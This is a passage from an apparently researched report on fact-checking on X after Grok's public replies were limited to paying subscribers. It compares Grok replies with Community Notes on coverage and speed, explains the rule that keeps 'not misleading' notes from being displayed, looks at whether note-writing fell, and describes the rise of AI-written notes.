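Non-paying users could instead ask in the Grok tab or on Grok's own website, but other readers of the thread would not see the reply. This is usually a small loss, since very few people saw most of Grok's replies in threads.

A user can also paste a private Grok answer into the thread. Others can then read it, but they have less reason to trust it. With a tagged request, everyone can read the question and see that the answer came from the @grok account. Someone who pastes an answer may have edited it, or may have reworded the question until Grok agreed with them.

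A public reply also has its own web address, so people can cite it. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) found that 2.6% of a sample of 1,332 notes that people wrote between November 2025 and January 2026 linked to the @grok account, while 1.6% linked to Reuters.

On a widely seen post, a non-paying user may not need to ask Grok, because a subscriber has probably already done so. Users tagged Grok 353 times about the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport in June 2025. If 11% to 20% of those requests came from accounts with a check mark, about 40 to 70 would have remained under a paywall. An obscure post, however, may have no other questions under it.

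Non-paying users may also get a public reply by trying again a few hours later, if X now turns them away only when demand is high.

### Perplexity's bot on X

AskPerplexity, the bot that the AI search company Perplexity ran on X, would be the closest replacement for tagging Grok if it still answers. It was active in 2025, when it received some of the fact-checking requests that Indicator reports. In their 2026 study, Bobek and colleagues describe it as "also available on X", but they cite a 2025 page and did not test the bot.

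X's February 2026 limit on automated replies should not have stopped AskPerplexity, because software can still answer posts that mention its account. But Perplexity also has to pay for every answer, and may have withdrawn the bot or restricted who can use it. Nobody appears to have reported whether it answered non-paying users after March 2026, though a single reply to a free account would show that it did.

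### How often notes covered the posts people asked about

*Fact-check?* offers the best comparison between Grok and Community Notes, because it follows both on the same posts shortly before X restricted the tag. Wack and Warren removed posts from their sample that had since disappeared or were replies, then matched the remaining 29,294 to Community Notes data from 1 October.

Contributors wrote at least one note on 15.6% of these posts, and X displayed a note on 3.3%. Grok answered at least 30,390 requests about the same posts, or about 30 for every post with a displayed note.

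When X did display a note, it appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first request, compared with 59 seconds for a Grok reply. About a quarter of the displayed notes appeared within three hours, and 82.7% within a day. But on 45.5% of the posts that received any note, contributors had written one before anyone in the sample tagged Grok.

Most of the delay in Community Notes seems to come from waiting for ratings. Among notes that get a verdict from raters, the median time from writing to verdict is about six hours, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Earlier research cited in *Needs More Ratings* (2026) found that notes typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had taken place.

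Coverage also depends heavily on how popular a post is. This table divides the questioned posts into fifths by their number of likes.

| Questioned posts | Median likes | Any note | Displayed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least liked fifth | 161 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Second fifth | 1,400 | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Third fifth | 4,394 | 14.3% | 3.8% |
| Fourth fifth | 11,151 | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Most liked fifth | 36,039 | 34.4% | 6.2% |

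Notes are therefore rarest on the posts where a non-paying user is also least likely to find a subscriber's question to Grok. They are almost useless for checking claims in replies, since only one of the 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok about had a displayed note.

Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree keeps many notes from appearing, especially on political posts. Contributors wrote notes on 20.2% of the questioned posts about politics and government, but X displayed one on only 2.7%. For posts about technology, the figures were 15.2% and 5.1%.

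These figures may slightly understate how often notes appeared, because 11.5% of the questioned posts were no longer available by August 2026, and some of those may have had notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which notes roughly doubled the odds that users deleted misleading posts.

A displayed Community Note helps other readers much more than most Grok replies do, because everyone who sees the post can read the note. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's owner, cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a post received a note.

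The overlap was even smaller in spring 2025. Bobek and colleagues found that 4.9% of the 69,157 posts they sampled had a note of any kind. But the sample includes posts under which people tagged Grok to joke or ask general questions, and these seldom need a correction. Where the user had asked for a fact-check, 10% of the posts had a note and 2.2% had a displayed one, which is closer to the 2026 figures.

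Bobek and colleagues found that the number of times people tagged Grok about a post did not predict whether it would get a displayed note, after accounting for the post's likes, replies, reposts and other features. Contributors do not seem to have treated many questions to Grok as a sign that a post needed their attention. They may not have noticed the questions, which were mostly deep in the replies.

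### Why a note cannot confirm that a post is true

Community Notes cannot help with the roughly half of questioned posts that Grok judged true, because X shows the public only notes that call a post "potentially misleading". Anyone who writes a note must choose either that label or "not misleading" for the post, and other contributors can see and rate both kinds of note.

Wack and Warren found the rule in the program's public code. A note needs the status "Helpful" to appear under a post, and the code removes every "not misleading" note from consideration before it assigns that status. Good ratings make no difference. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts, 27.3% of all the notes there, and X displayed none of them. Raters had marked them helpful more often than the notes that called a post misleading, by 60.6% to 50.0%. (These are simple shares of ratings, which do not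 show whether people who usually disagree had agreed on the notes.)

The rule goes back to March 2022, when X, then called Twitter, stopped giving "not misleading" notes any status. It said raters often considered them unnecessary, but the surviving ratings do not support this very well. In 2022, raters gave "note not needed" as a reason in 11.2% of their unfavourable ratings of these notes, compared with 49.4% for notes that called a post misleading. Later that year, X began giving "not misleading" notes a status again, but not the one they need to be displayed. X says it plans to let them be displayed eventually.

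A reasonable argument for the rule is that a note confirming an ordinary true post would take up raters' time and add clutter, when most readers never doubted the post. But people who ask Grok about a post do doubt it, and the absence of a note is only weak evidence that the post is true. If Grok's verdicts are correct, 51.4% of all the posts were true, compared with about 52.8% of those without a displayed note. A displayed note is much more informative, since Grok judged about four in five of the posts that had one to be false.

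Even then, the note may not mean the post's main claim is wrong. Wack and Warren had a language model classify the 171 notes that X displayed on posts Grok had judged true. Of these, 57.3% directly contradicted the post's main claim, so either Grok or the note was wrong. Another 37.4% accepted or did not dispute the main claim, but objected to how the post presented it, added context or corrected a detail.

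Professional fact-checking sites are also free, and they have much the same gap. Across 39 organisations, only 8% of the claims with a verdict were rated true. One exception is *Wisconsin Watch*, which answers readers' questions and found 73.7% of the claims it checked to be true. The difference probably comes from who chooses the claims, since fact-checkers look for falsehoods worth correcting, while readers ask about whatever they are unsure of.

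### Whether tagging reduced note-writing

Community Notes depend on volunteers, and some of them may have stopped writing notes once they could ask Grok. Glauser reports that Renault and colleagues found that note submissions fell substantially around the time tagging began in March 2025. In the data behind *Fact-check?*, the number of notes fell 23%, from about 1,046,000 in 2024 to 810,000 in 2025.

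The timing alone does not show that Grok caused the fall, because other changes in early 2025 could have had the same effect. For example, interest in political arguments may have dropped after the US election of November 2024, or volunteers may have grown tired of writing notes that X never displayed.

The number of people writing notes also fell. Indicator counted between 30,000 and 40,000 authors a month throughout 2024, and the number mostly declined in 2025. It later reported a decline of 8.4%, although the number of people writing in Japanese had grown by 8%. Japanese users could presumably tag Grok too, so the tag cannot have had the same effect everywhere.

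The number of notes fell much more than the number of authors, which suggests that those who stayed wrote less. People may have turned to Grok for some of their checks, but fatigue could also explain the drop.

The March 2026 restriction offers a rough test of whether Grok had been drawing people away from Community Notes. If it had, limiting Grok's replies to paying subscribers should have brought some of them back. Contributors submitted about 877,000 notes in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, but software wrote a growing share of them, so the increase does not by itself show that people returned.

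People do not seem to be writing many more notes than before the restriction. R Street Institute counted between 54,000 and 70,000 human notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026. Miller and colleagues report that over 28 days in June, the company's own AI writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts and wrote 41% of all proposed notes. This implies that all other writers produced about 58,000 notes, or 62,000 over a full month. (The figure could be a few thousand higher, because the AI writer sometimes submitted two notes on one post.) The monthly figure is within R Street's earlier range for human notes, even though it includes some notes by other AI writers.

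This does not rule out an effect. The AI writer often reached a post first, which may have discouraged people who would otherwise have returned to writing notes. A weekly count of human-written notes around 12 March would be a better test. X's public data make this possible because they record when each note was written and let researchers separate human authors from software, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

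### Notes written by language models

X began letting software write Community Notes in 2025 and admitted the first AI writer that September. Developers can now run programs that find posts, research them and propose notes, while human raters still decide which notes X displays. For non-paying users, these notes are the closest free equivalent of a public fact-check by Grok, though they cannot count on a post receiving one.

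MIT researchers Li and Bakker tested an AI program that wrote notes on X posts from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. The program received posts that enough users had flagged as possibly misleading. A Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, and then OpenAI's GPT-5 mini decided whether the post needed a note. It declined 29% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. It wrote notes on the rest, and each note had to pass checks of its links, length and tone before submission.

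The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. X displayed 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the 1,332 human notes on the same posts. But the program started at a disadvantage because it could process a post only after users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes were written first. The program's notes also received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and X's scoring system marks down notes with few ratings.

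Individual ratings were more favourable to the program. On a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, politically moderate raters gave human notes an average of about 0.79 and the program's notes about 0.10 more. When Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups, this advantage shrank to around 0.01 among right-leaning raters. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the program's notes still scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many would have qualified for display could have been due to chance.

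Raters thought the program's notes cited better sources and used more neutral language than human ones. They tagged its notes as incorrect about as often as human notes, but more often as unnecessary, frequently because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally. It did best on health claims and conspiracy theories. It had little or no advantage on AI-generated content, so it would not reliably make up for Grok's failures with fake war footage.

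R Street Institute found a much larger advantage for AI writers across the whole program. From September 2025 to March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Part of the gap exists because X only displays notes that call a post misleading. AI writers can only write notes of that kind, but 17.6% of human notes were not. Excluding those raises the human rate to about 11%. Differences in which posts AI and human writers wrote about probably explain much of the rest, since the human rate was also 18% on the posts in Li and Bakker's test.

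The volume of AI notes has grown quickly since then. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 52% by itself, using two versions of Grok. X was therefore charging people to question Grok in public while using Grok to write public notes that were free to read. X's software selected the posts for these notes, and human raters decided which notes were shown.

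According to Miller and colleagues, the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, so the 3.3% coverage figure in *Fact-check?* may be too low for late 2026. The increase also makes the system more dependent on one company's models, and two notes by Grok are not independent opinions. Keith Coleman, who runs the program at X, told Indicator that people "clearly value" notes from AI writers. Raters can still reject any of these notes, which limits the risk but does not remove it, because they can only choose among proposed notes.

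X added another kind of AI note in February 2026. Grok drafts a "collaborative note", contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may include those changes in a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions up to 5 May. X displayed them less often than other notes, mainly because too few people rated them, but most were on posts that had no other note. Non-paying users cannot get one on demand, because only contributors with a strong record can start the process. The system also rejects drafts that are not in English, and only about half of all tagged requests are in English.

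Any user can request an ordinary Community Note, and several requests move a post into the smaller lists that AI writers search first. Tagging Grok may also help, even if Grok doesn't answer. X treats posts such as "@grok is this true?" as a sign that a claim needs checking, and one can be enough to put the post being questioned on the largest list. Miller and colleagues mention no requirement that the user be a subscriber. But the chance of a note appearing is small. The largest list contained 682,889 posts over 28 days in June, and the Community Writer's notes appeared under about 3,600 posts, or roughly one for every 190 on the list.
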